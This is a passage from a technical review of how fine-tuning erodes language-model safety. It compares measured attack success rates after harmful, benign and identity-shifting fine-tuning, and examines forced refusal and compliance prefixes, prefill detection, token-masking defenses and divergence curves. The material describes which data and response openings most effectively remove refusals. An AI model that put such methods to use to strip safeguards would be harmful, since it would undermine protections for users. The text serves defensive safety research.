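$$0.78\times0.037+0.973\times0.963\approx0.029+0.937\approx0.97$$

which is close to the 96% that Kazdan and colleagues measured directly. The route through refusal supplies only about 0.03 of the 0.97. Even if every refusal had ended in harmful content, it could have supplied no more than 0.037, because the model opens with a refusal that rarely. The jump from 3.67% to 78% therefore hardly affects the overall ASR.

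The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of each change alone. If the aligned model kept its conditional rates but opened with a refusal 3.7% of the time instead of 90.67%, its predicted ASR would rise from about 11% to 84%. If it kept its own openings but had the harmfully fine-tuned model's two conditional rates, its predicted ASR would rise to 80%. Either change would be enough to make the model mostly unsafe, and harmful training produces both.

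A large effect at the opening therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. The change to the opening tokens explains nearly all of the harm that a user of the fine-tuned model would see, as the first view says. But if a defender repairs the opening, a second change, in the later tokens, does almost as much damage.

### How a forced refusal differs from a natural one

The identity also closely predicts the ASR of the identity-shifting model, at 73.1% against a measured 73%. It fits the other two rows less well. It predicts 11.4% for the aligned model, whose measured ASR is 8.7%, and 75.5% for the model trained to open with eager agreement, whose measured ASR is only 56%.

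The identity is exact, so the error must come from the measurements, which use one fixed phrase to represent every natural opening of its kind. A response that starts with "Sure! Here's" commits to giving content immediately. Many natural responses that don't open with a refusal make a weaker commitment, or make the same one and don't follow through. The paper reproduces one response in which a fine-tuned Llama-3 cheerfully agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence. For the model trained on eager agreement, the measured ASR implies that at most 64% of its natural non-refusing openings led to harm, while "Sure! Here's" led to harm 86.3% of the time.

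A forced refusal has a similar problem. The harmfully trained model naturally refused only 11 of the 300 requests, probably among those that still triggered its safety training most strongly. The 78% is an average over all 300, including the 289 it would have answered. $P(H\mid R)$ might have been much lower if it could have been measured on the 11 natural refusals alone.

The forced words may also differ from what the model would have written itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell inserted text from their own. They found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it favored independent or blockbuster games, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. When asked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these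 insertions as not its own, depending on how they were made, and never flagged its own text. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion.

In further tests, Wang and colleagues found that detection depended mainly on a mismatch in style, while returning to the usual answer depended mainly on a mismatch in preference. For a model that has learned to comply, a refusal placed at the start of its response is a mismatch in preference. The model may abandon the refusal partly because it conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise have given.

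This makes 78% a poor estimate of how often the model would abandon a refusal of its own, but it doesn't account for the difference between kinds of training. The identity-shifting model also complied with most harmful requests when it answered freely, so a forced refusal was unlike its usual responses too, yet it produced harmful content after one only 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested much larger models on harmless preferences, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be less sensitive to inserted text.

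### When the aligned model writes the opening

Kazdan and colleagues had the original aligned model write the first 15 tokens of each response and the fine-tuned model write the rest. Unlike a stock phrase, this opening fits the request, and it is a refusal only when the aligned model would have refused. They proposed the method as a simple defense, but it also tests how deep into a response fine-tuning changes safety, because the fine-tuned model writes all the later tokens.

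They ran it on three aligned models, adding Google's Gemma-2-9B-It and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. The benign data came from HelpSteer, a standard collection of requests and helpful answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned model writes everything | Aligned model writes the first 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful | 96% | 72% |
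| Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer | 47% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful | 98% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HelpSteer | 34% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful | 98% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | HelpSteer | 60% | 19% |

When responses began with the safe opening, the attack success rate (ASR) after harmful fine-tuning was still 75% to 86% of its original value, compared with about a third after benign fine-tuning. All three models show this pattern, so it isn't specific to Llama-3.

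Before fine-tuning, the aligned Llama-3 model had an ASR of about 9% on these requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by roughly five percentage points, to 13.6%, when the opening was restored, compared with 38 points when it was not. For Gemma, the aligned model's ASR was about 5%, and the increase with the opening restored was about seven points.

It is also possible to work out roughly what happened after the refusals alone. The aligned Llama-3 opens with a refusal on 90.67% of requests. Suppose that every one of the other 9.33% ended in harm. To reach an ASR of 72%, the harmfully trained model must then have produced harmful content after

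$$\frac{0.72-0.0933}{0.9067}\approx0.69$$

of the refusals. If none of the other openings ended in harm, the figure would be $0.72/0.9067\approx0.79$. The true rate lies between 69% and 79%, so a specific refusal written for the request worked little better than the stock phrase. For the model trained on HelpSteer, the same calculation gives between 5% and 15%.

These results can also be used to check the stock phrases. The aligned model's 90.67% refusal rate and the conditional rates from the forced openings together predict an ASR of 80% for the harmfully trained model (measured: 72%), 13% for the identity-shifting model (measured: 14%) and 11% for the one trained on eager agreement (measured: 10%). Predictions based on these phrases are wrong for some free responses, but fairly accurate for what happens after an aligned opening.

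OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of HelpSteer's examples as harmful, compared with 90% of the harmful dataset. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, and other flagged examples may help erode refusals. The flagged examples make it harder to attribute the remaining excess to purely benign data, but they strengthen the contrast with harmful training, since the later tokens changed so little despite them.

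Guo and colleagues provide the main counterexample for benign fine-tuning. After benign training, their Llama-3.1 model with 256 safety examples abandoned its refusal about a third of the time when forced to begin with an apology, while the one with about 10,000 almost never did. General damage doesn't explain the difference, because the model with more safety examples lost slightly more on MMLU (16 points compared with 14).

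The earlier safety training is a more likely reason. GPT-4o wrote the refusals in the larger set, and it usually refuses with an apology. The model trained on them had therefore probably seen "I'm sorry" lead to a complete refusal thousands of times. For the other model, the phrase was a weaker signal to refuse. How well a restored opening works depends on both the fine-tuning data and what the model learned to write after that opening.

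Guo and colleagues also trained more intensively than Kazdan and colleagues, who made only one pass over their data. Benign training can evidently change the later tokens if it is intense enough or the earlier safety training was limited enough.

All of these tests enforce a safe opening. They provide little evidence about whether benign training weakens a model's ability to stop after a harmful opening, because the aligned Llama-3 had little of that ability to begin with. It already responded harmfully 87% of the time after "Sure! Here's". In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that brief benign training can remove most of the late refusals in a model trained to recover from harmful openings.

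### How much harmful training the deeper change takes

The harmful and ordinary runs differ in how much they damaged safety as well as in their training data. Harmful training raised Llama-3's attack success rate to 96%, while training on HelpSteer raised it to 47%. Perhaps any training that damaged safety as badly as the harmful data did would also change the later tokens.

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the harmful run with smaller datasets, which make the attack weaker. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

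| Harmful examples | Fine-tuned model writes everything | Aligned model writes the opening | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 100 | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 57% | 65% |
| 4,800 | 96% | 72% | 78% |

The model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples behaves much like the one trained on HelpSteer. Its ASR is 39% when it answers freely and 16% when its response begins with an aligned opening, compared with 47% and 13.6% for the HelpSteer model. When the two kinds of training do similar overall damage, that damage is about equally shallow.

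The deeper change appears with more data. Going from 1,000 to 4,800 examples raised the ASR by only four points when the model chose its own opening, because it was already near its ceiling, but by 13 points after a forced refusal. The first test alone would have missed most of the effect of the additional training. These results fit the idea that once a model has learned the new opening, training shifts to tokens it still predicts badly.

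Harmful and benign training therefore differ partly in degree, but the identity-shifting runs suggest that this isn't the only difference. With 1,000 examples, Llama-3 had a free ASR of 73% and an ASR of 3% after a forced refusal. With 5,000 examples, the free ASR was still 73%, and the ASR after a forced refusal rose only to 5%. Training on more of these examples didn't produce the deeper change in Llama-3, even though the model complied with most harmful requests.

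Gemma did not show this sequence. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had no measurable effect, while fine-tuning on 1,000 raised its free ASR to 97% and its ASR after a forced refusal to 91%. The opening may have changed before the later tokens at some size in between, but nobody measured those sizes.

Identity-shifting data also behaved differently in Gemma. A forced refusal was followed by harmful content 32% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 14% of the time after 5,000. The same type of data can seem to cause a shallow change in one model and a fairly deep one in another. Kazdan and colleagues showed that some harmless-looking data can produce a deep change, so filtering out openly harmful examples doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning won't change the later tokens.

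### A disagreement about identity-shifting data

In an earlier paper, *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fine-tuned model can complete a refusal that it is made to begin. Harmful data and identity-shifting data both severely damaged this ability, but the identity-shifting data did more damage, the reverse of the result on Llama-3.

Leong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of each kind for five passes. Afterwards, GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score to about 75% of each model's responses to HEx-PHI. For the refusal test, the aligned model wrote five refusals to each request in a new set of short harmful requests. They cut these refusals off at various lengths, up to 50 tokens, and had the fine-tuned models continue them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the results.

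The normalized unsafe rate is the number of unsafe responses with the refusal prefix divided by the number without it, so a rate of 50% means the prefix halved the number of unsafe responses. Even with a 50-token refusal prefix, which is usually long enough to state the reason for refusing, the rate was still around 50%. It was generally higher for the identity-shifting model than for the harmfully trained one. A system prompt that asked for safe behavior helped both models only slightly.

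In both studies, fine-tuning on harmful data changed more than the opening of the response. The older result is in one way more striking, because 50 tokens is a long refusal and the training took only five updates. It is also easier to compare directly with the base-model results, because both came from Llama-2-7B.

The difference in measures doesn't explain the conflict over identity-shifting data. Dividing the Llama-3 figures in the same way gives a normalized rate of $78/96\approx81\%$ for harmful training and $5/73\approx7\%$ for identity-shifting. Prefix length doesn't explain it either, because longer refusals should make harmful content less likely, yet Leong and colleagues found more of it after 50 tokens than Kazdan and colleagues did after a four-word phrase.

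The judges might matter a little, but they probably don't explain the high unsafe rates in the earlier tests. Kazdan and colleagues report that Llama Guard can label a harmful response safe because it begins with a refusal. If this happened in the earlier tests, the true unsafe rates were even higher than reported.

The remaining differences are in the models and the training data. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had different safety training, and the Gemma results show that the effect of identity-shifting data varies by model. The datasets also differ more than their shared name suggests. Leong and colleagues repeated ten examples five times, so nearly everything the model learned concerned obedience. Kazdan and colleagues added an obedient identity and a fixed phrase to thousands of ordinary answers. Once Llama-3 had learned the phrase, most of the remaining training was on normal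 helpful text.

A plausible explanation is that concentrated training on obedience teaches the model to obey throughout the response, while the diluted version mostly teaches it a new way to begin. Neither study tested this. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the ten examples and Llama-2 on the large dataset would show whether the model or the data caused the difference.

Leong and colleagues show that fine-tuning on a dataset without harmful answers can still damage a model's safety in the later tokens. They didn't fine-tune on ordinary benign data, so their results can't show whether its effects are shallower than those of harmful data.

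### Recognizing a harmful request

If harmful training stopped the model from recognizing harmful requests, that could explain why it doesn't complete refusals. Nothing would then trigger a refusal at any later token.

To test recognition of harmful requests, Leong and colleagues examined each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the response began. At each of the 32 layers, they tried to separate harmful from harmless requests using the average difference between the aligned model's internal states for the two. The separation was clear from about layer 14 to the end in the aligned model, and almost the same in the identity-shifting model. In the harmfully trained model, it was also clear at layer 14 but dropped sharply after layer 19, so the information was much weaker near the output.

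Benign training seems to resemble identity-shifting in this respect. In the DataShield study, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable after benign fine-tuning. The models' internal scores for the harmfulness of harmful requests even tended to rise, but so did their scores for compliance.

This difference between harmful and benign training is real, but it concerns the network's layers at a single position, so it doesn't measure how far into a response the change extends. It also doesn't predict which models complete their refusals. In the tests on Llama-2, identity-shifting data left recognition intact but damaged refusal completion more than harmful data did.

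The size of the change at the first token doesn't predict how likely a model is to abandon a refusal. Harmful training lowered the logit of "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 14.9. Identity-shifting training lowered it by only 6.6, but the identity-shifted model was more likely to abandon a refusal.

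## The view that token position is the wrong thing to measure

If the change at the first token doesn't predict whether a model will abandon a refusal, token position may be a poor guide to what fine-tuning has done. Some papers from 2026 instead propose measuring which tokens in the training data damage safety, wherever they appear in an answer. Others propose measuring which behavior the training replaces, and whether the replacement carries over to requests absent from the training data.

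Part of the disagreement comes from the word "position", which can mean a place in the training answers or a place in the responses the fine-tuned model writes. The two needn't match, since training on late tokens could still make the start of a response less safe.

### Choosing tokens by risk

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, studied fine-tuning on a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instruction examples and 22,000 harmful ones. They wanted to find the tokens at which the model moves toward unsafe behavior. Divergence from the aligned model can't show this alone, because it also counts harmless changes of style. They therefore made a second reference point, a safety-degraded model fine-tuned on harmful examples. At each token of the training data, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's divergence from the degraded model from its divergence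 from the aligned one:

$$\Delta_t=D_t^{\text{aligned}}-D_t^{\text{degraded}}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model diverges by 0.8 from the aligned model and by 0.1 from the degraded one. The difference of 0.7 marks an unsafe shift. If it diverges by 0.8 from both, the difference is zero. The model has moved just as far from where it started, but it is no closer to the degraded model than to the aligned one.

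The largest unsafe shifts came in the first few tokens, where signs of willingness replaced the refusal prefix. Others came later, some on openly harmful words such as "crime" and some on words that look innocuous. However, the only later position the paper singles out is token 7, which most researchers would still count as part of the opening. The shifts on innocuous words are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's red-teaming conversations supplied harmful examples for both the degraded model and the training mixture. The two models may therefore have picked up the same conversational style along with the same harmful content.

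Li and colleagues masked the first five tokens of every training answer to see whether the opening could explain the damage. The model still read those tokens as context, but they were left out of the loss, so it was not directly trained to produce them. This improved safety on HEx-PHI compared with standard fine-tuning but hurt performance on ordinary tasks. In some tasks the first tokens are the answer, as when a reply to a multiple-choice question starts with the letter of the correct option.

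Li and colleagues describe the safety gain as minor, which is evidence against the idea that the loss on the first five tokens causes nearly all the damage. But the masked model still trained on 22,000 harmful answers from the sixth token on, and this training could have changed its openings as well as its later tokens. The test doesn't separate these two effects.

Their proposed method, TOSS, ignores position. It scores each training token $y_t$ using the degraded model and a utility model, which they fine-tuned on a small sample of ordinary task data:

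$$S(y_t)=\log P_{\text{degraded}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P_{\text{utility}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 under the degraded model and 0.1 under the utility model scores $\ln 6\approx1.79$. A token with the same probability under both models scores 0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%, so it can mask many tokens in a harmful answer and none in an ordinary one. TOSS-Pro, an extended version, retrains the degraded model on the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, then scores the dataset again.

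Each win rate in the table is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred a model's response to that of a model with standard fine-tuning, so standard fine-tuning scores 50. SEAL is an earlier method that discards whole examples, and SlimOrca is the test of ordinary tasks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B, HEx-PHI | Llama-2-7B, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
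| Random token masking | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS beats SEAL on both safety and ordinary tasks, which suggests that useful and damaging tokens often occur in the same example. A variant that used the same scores to discard whole examples also did much worse than TOSS.

A high win rate doesn't mean the model is safe. In a test where the training data included a category of harm that the degraded model had never seen, TOSS had a win rate of 90.8 on HEx-PHI, but its ASR was still 53.0%, down from 87.6% with standard fine-tuning. The paper computes ASR by matching refusal phrases, which may inflate it. The average harmfulness score fell further, from 4.17 to 2.40 out of 5. Oddly, masking tokens at random gave Llama-3 a win rate of 65.0 on HEx-PHI, nearly as high as SEAL's.

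TOSS's advantage over SEAL nearly vanished in a test without openly harmful data. TOSS scored 55.8 on HEx-PHI and SEAL scored 55.6, although TOSS still did better on ordinary tasks. Most of the evidence for choosing individual tokens therefore comes from mixtures with many harmful answers. Even those results don't establish that position is irrelevant, because TOSS masks tokens throughout the answers. Applying the TOSS mask only to the opening tokens, and then only to the later ones, would show how much each part contributes.

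### Which tokens spread misalignment

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) asked a similar question about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. This is a different failure from complying with harmful requests. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may give hostile answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on such advice. They measured how much that training had raised the log-probability of each of about 409,000 response tokens in the data. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase.

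The highest-scoring tokens were often words that made the advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and were rarely medical terms. Uncommon words tend to score higher whatever they mean, so Masud and Parvez also compared tokens to which the original model had assigned about the same probability. The pattern held in Llama but mostly disappeared in a Qwen model. The evidence that overconfident wording is responsible for the effect therefore comes from only one model family.

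Their causal test worked in both families. They trained small new models on the same data and masked the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers to non-medical questions that were misaligned.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The choice of tokens mattered, since masking the same number at random didn't help. But high-scoring tokens tend to be surprising, and surprising tokens contribute most to the loss, so masking them removed much more than 40% of the training signal. Llama's perplexity on held-out bad advice, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose from 6.3 to 12.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning less overall. Masud and Parvez ran each condition once and suggest masking random tokens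 that are equally surprising as a next step.

The scores weren't analyzed by position, so the results aren't evidence against a concentration at the opening. The answers average about 60 tokens, so a 40% mask covers about 24 tokens per answer, enough to include the entire opening. If the first tokens of these answers are unusually surprising, as they are in harmful fine-tuning, many of them may have been masked.

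### Replacing refusal with compliance

In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues start from the behavior that training replaces. Fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers teaches a model to comply where it used to refuse. Aligned models also refuse some harmless requests, such as those worded like harmful ones, and training on ordinary answers to these requires the same change. If the model learns to refuse less in general, it may comply with harmful requests it never saw in training.

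To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests that it often refused, paired with harmless answers. Two of the datasets had the same answers and nearly equal initial refusal rates, 0.91 and 0.94. After 300 updates, the model trained on the first dataset had an ASR of 0.69 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, while the model trained on the second had an ASR of 0.05.

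Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut in the second dataset, where a surface feature of the requests let the model fit the answers without becoming less likely to refuse elsewhere. The first dataset had no such feature, so the model had to make a more general change. Across nine datasets, the initial refusal rate alone barely predicted the later ASR (rank correlation 0.10). Among the three datasets without the shortcut, however, ASR rose from 0.11 to 0.32 and then 0.69 as initial refusals became more common.

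Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, though a fourteenfold difference is much less likely to be. The shortcut is an interpretation, because the researchers cannot measure in advance whether a given dataset contains one.

The comparison exposes a weakness in the evidence that benign fine-tuning acts through the opening tokens. Because the two datasets had the same answers and similar initial refusal rates, the first tokens of those answers were probably about equally unlikely under the model. A plot of gradient size by position would then show a similar peak for both, although one dataset did serious damage to safety and the other almost none. Qi and colleagues had only this kind of plot for SQL and SAMSum. A large gradient on the opening tokens shows that the model must learn a new way to start its answers to the training requests, but not whether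 it will also start its answers to harmful requests differently.

This study's ASR also relies on matching refusal phrases, but a separate judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The main benign dataset, designed to avoid shortcuts, raised Llama-3.1's ASR from 0.01 to 0.94 but its average harmfulness only from 1.01 to 2.82. Openly harmful data raised the average to 4.64. The model trained on benign data had almost stopped refusing, yet its answers were much less harmful than those of the model trained on harmful data. A change in the later tokens caused by harmful data would explain this difference, but there could be other causes. A test with an enforced opening would be more direct.

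A comparison of weight changes early in training also complicates the claim that both kinds of data teach the same thing. It covered one type of weight matrix and used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Overall, the changes from the new benign data were much more like those from ordinary benign data (a similarity of 0.62) than those from two harmful datasets (0.14 and 0.30). But in the small set of weights where the two benign runs differed most, the new data came somewhat closer to harmful training than ordinary data did.

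The second is a control that the researchers call unresolved. They trained on the same harmless requests with refusals as the target answers, to check that learning to comply caused the damage, rather than the requests themselves. ASR fell to zero, but one version of the model then refused every ordinary request and another refused two-thirds of them. With refusals this widespread, the control doesn't establish whether selective refusal would have survived.

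The move from refusing to complying may explain some of the damage from benign fine-tuning, but not all of it, because a benign dataset can weaken safety even when the model initially refuses few of its requests. The study also tested 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked for their resemblance to harmful data. Llama-3.1 initially refused only 2% of these requests, but after training on them its average harmfulness on HarmBench was 2.24, compared with 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. SQL and SAMSum are similar, since an aligned model has little reason to refuse to write a query or summarize a chat.

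### A model's tendency to continue what it has begun

Lyu and colleagues argue, on different grounds, that depth isn't the whole explanation. They point to autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer. They found that harmful content can start even after a long refusal if something shifts the response onto a harmful course, so a model that refuses for many tokens can still be unsafe.

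They suggest comparing how strongly the model prefers a harmful continuation $h$ to a refusal $r$ at any point in a response:

$$\Phi_t=\log\pi(h\mid x,y_{\leq t})-\log\pi(r\mid x,y_{\leq t})$$

Here $y_{\leq t}$ is the response so far. A positive value means the model favors the harmful continuation. The value depends on the preceding text, so it can differ greatly between two responses at the same position.

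This usefully corrects the idea that a model is safe up to some fixed depth and unsafe beyond it. But it concerns how aligned models continue a response and doesn't rule out a special role for the opening in fine-tuning. The same paper's gradient theorem uses this tendency to explain why training changes the opening most.

The tendency can't fully explain harmful fine-tuning, either. If it were the only factor, a model would finish a refusal it had begun, but Kazdan and colleagues' harmfully trained Llama-3 usually abandoned a forced refusal even though the response had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

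### Where models still decide most refusals

Defenders of the first view can reply that, whatever causes the damage, most refusals are still decided in the opening of the response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. In Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" did the same. Researchers who choose tokens by word rather than by position still find some of the same ones. The list of safety-related tokens in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with "I" and "'m".

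In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used this regularity to preserve refusals when a model samples its words more randomly than usual. Their program has the model begin its most probable response, then restarts with random sampling as soon as the text no longer matches a known refusal opening. Across seven models, including some from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families, this preserved an average of 98.3% of refusals at the most random setting, compared with 91.9% without the check. At least 98.1% of the requests that a model wouldn't have refused still went to random sampling. A few tokens were usually enough to tell whether the model was refusing.

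The opening works differently in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. Readers therefore can't tell from the first token whether these models will refuse, but changing that token can still affect the outcome. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related token cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases, up to eight tokens, were not consistently better.

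*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives similar evidence for the larger of these two models. On requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results, consistent refusal or consistent compliance. The decision came early, but there was no refusal prefix, and the result depended on how the model framed the request.

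All these models write the response from the first token to the last, so we can't tell whether it matters more that a token is written early or that it appears early in the text. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two, because they start with a blank response and fill in tokens over many steps, in any order. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a short refusal or agreement at different points in a blank 128-token response, then let the model fill in the rest. The table gives the ASR for two such models, LLaDA and Dream.

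| Model | Phrase placed | No phrase | Near token 1 | Near token 32 | Near token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA aligned | Agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream aligned | Agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |

The phrase was always in place before the model wrote anything, but its effect shrank as it was placed further into the response. Near token 96, the effect was still large in LLaDA, so fixing text early in generation matters wherever that text appears. Position matters too, because the effect had almost disappeared near token 96 in Dream. Some of the decline may be mechanical, since a refusal that late leaves plenty of room for harmful content before it.

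Most of the claims in this third view are compatible with a special role for the opening. Training on tokens late in a response can weaken refusals that a model would have made in its first few words. The shift from refusing to complying that Wang, Hu and colleagues study also normally appears in the opening, and they measure it partly by the probability of a fixed refusal sentence that starts with "I can't". Their contribution is to ask when a new way of opening spreads to harmful requests. Harmful content after a long refusal is also compatible with a special role for the opening, since a model can decide most refusals at the start and still produce harmful content later.

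The claim that token position doesn't matter at all conflicts with Li and colleagues' own finding that the largest unsafe shifts come first. The idea that harmful and benign data teach the same behavior is also hard to reconcile with Kazdan and colleagues' results, in which Llama-3 usually abandoned forced refusals after harmful training but rarely after identity-shifting.

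## What a per-token divergence curve can and cannot show

Per-token divergence curves are the most direct evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes the opening tokens. But a curve compares two models only on a particular set of texts, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model continues other texts.

The curve is often computed on harmful answers, so after the opening it compares how the aligned and fine-tuned models continue an answer that is already harmful. If the aligned model would have continued it anyway, fine-tuning had little safety left to remove at that point. The divergence then stays low even if fine-tuning has badly damaged the model's behavior elsewhere.

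### A toy example with two steps

Suppose a response to a harmful request has two steps. The model first refuses or complies, and then it either produces harmful content or doesn't. The probabilities below are made up but resemble the rates Kazdan and colleagues measured by enforcing the opening of Llama-3's responses. The divergences are from the aligned model, in nats (natural-log units).

| | Aligned | After benign fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning |
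|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing at the opening | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Probability of harm after a compliant opening | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Probability of harm after a refusal | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Divergence at the opening | | 1.50 | 2.71 |
| Divergence after a compliant opening | | 0 | 0.06 |
| Divergence after a refusal | | 0.02 | 1.99 |

For example, the divergence at the opening after benign fine-tuning is

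$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.95}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.05}\approx-0.35+1.85=1.50$$

Per-token divergence curves for the same models distinguish benign from harmful fine-tuning on a refusal trajectory, but not on a harmful one. On the refusal trajectory, the curve for benign fine-tuning drops almost to zero, while the curve for harmful fine-tuning falls only to 1.99. On the harmful trajectory, the benign curve drops from 1.50 to 0 and the harmful one from 2.71 to 0.06. Both look shallow, so a reader who saw only those curves would conclude that the two kinds of fine-tuning do the same thing to different degrees.

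The divergence after a compliant opening was almost certain to be low, because the aligned model already produces harm there with probability 0.87. Even fine-tuning that removed every remaining safe response could raise the divergence only to $-\ln 0.87\approx0.14$. If the aligned model had produced harm there with probability 0.10 instead, the same harmfully fine-tuned model would have diverged from it by 2.10. How deep the damage looks on harmful text therefore depends on how far into the response the original safety training reached.

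Wang and colleagues faced a related problem in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which used the aligned model as a reference during fine-tuning. They were concerned that when the training answer is harmful, the reference model also receives that harmful text as input, which can make it less likely to refuse. They therefore added a second set of reference predictions, which the aligned model makes from the response so far without the prompt.

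Divergence can also be low late in a response because the text there is predictable, as Lyu and colleagues found for the later tokens of both refusals and harmful answers. When two models both assign high probability to the same word ending or the same next item in a list, their divergence at that point is small, even if one is much more likely to refuse the request.

### Which texts the published curves use

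Instead of a fixed set of answers, researchers can have the fine-tuned model write the text itself. The per-token divergences then add up to the divergence between the two models over whole responses:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\,[D_t]$$

Here $p$ is the fine-tuned model, $q$ is the aligned one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the beginnings that $p$ would write. This makes the model's own responses a natural choice for describing what users will see. But it gives little weight to situations that the model rarely gets into. In the toy example, the harmfully fine-tuned model refuses only 4% of the time, so its average divergence at the second step is

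$$0.04\times1.99+0.96\times0.06\approx0.14$$

The opening contributes 2.71 of the total divergence of 2.85, or 95%. If the aligned model wrote the openings instead, the average divergence at the second step would be about 1.90. The curve for the fine-tuned model's own responses would look shallow, even though that model abandons 78% of the refusals it is made to start.

Qi and colleagues computed their main curve for harmful fine-tuning on the fine-tuned model's own responses. Readers can't compare it directly with the same paper's curve for safety training or its gradient plots for benign fine-tuning, because these differ in the text, the models or even the quantity measured.

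*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) measured how far models diverged from the original after benign fine-tuning, using the fixed harmful answers to harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had collected. It found that models which diverged less in the first few tokens were safer. This supports a link between those tokens and safety, but divergence on harmful answers doesn't show whether the models would still complete a refusal.

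*SafeCOMM* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on telecom data with the base model instead of the aligned one. On harmful telecom requests, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. The paper presents this as token-level proof that telecom data degrades safety. But Qi and colleagues found a curve of the same shape in aligned models before any fine-tuning, so the shape alone isn't evidence of damage.

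What a high value means also depends on the reference model. At the start of a response, high divergence from the base model suggests that the safety training has survived, while high divergence from the aligned model suggests that it may not have.

| Study | Models compared | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, safety training | Aligned and base | Fixed harmful answers |
| Qi and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and aligned | The fine-tuned model's own responses |
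| *LookAhead Tuning*, benign fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and aligned | Fixed harmful answers |
| Zhang and colleagues (DataShield), benign fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and aligned | Unspecified responses to harmful requests |
| *SafeCOMM*, telecom fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and base | Unspecified responses to harmful telecom requests |
| Li and colleagues, mixed fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and two references, one aligned and one safety-degraded | The training data |

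None of the studies that specify which text they used compared a fine-tuned model with the aligned one on a fixed set of refusals, where the toy models differ most.

The curve also depends on which requests are used. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a safety training method for models that reason before they answer. The trained model diverged strongly from the original throughout the response on safety data, but the divergence stayed very low on general data. Both curves compare the same two models, so neither measures how much the training changed the model overall.

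### The direction of the divergence

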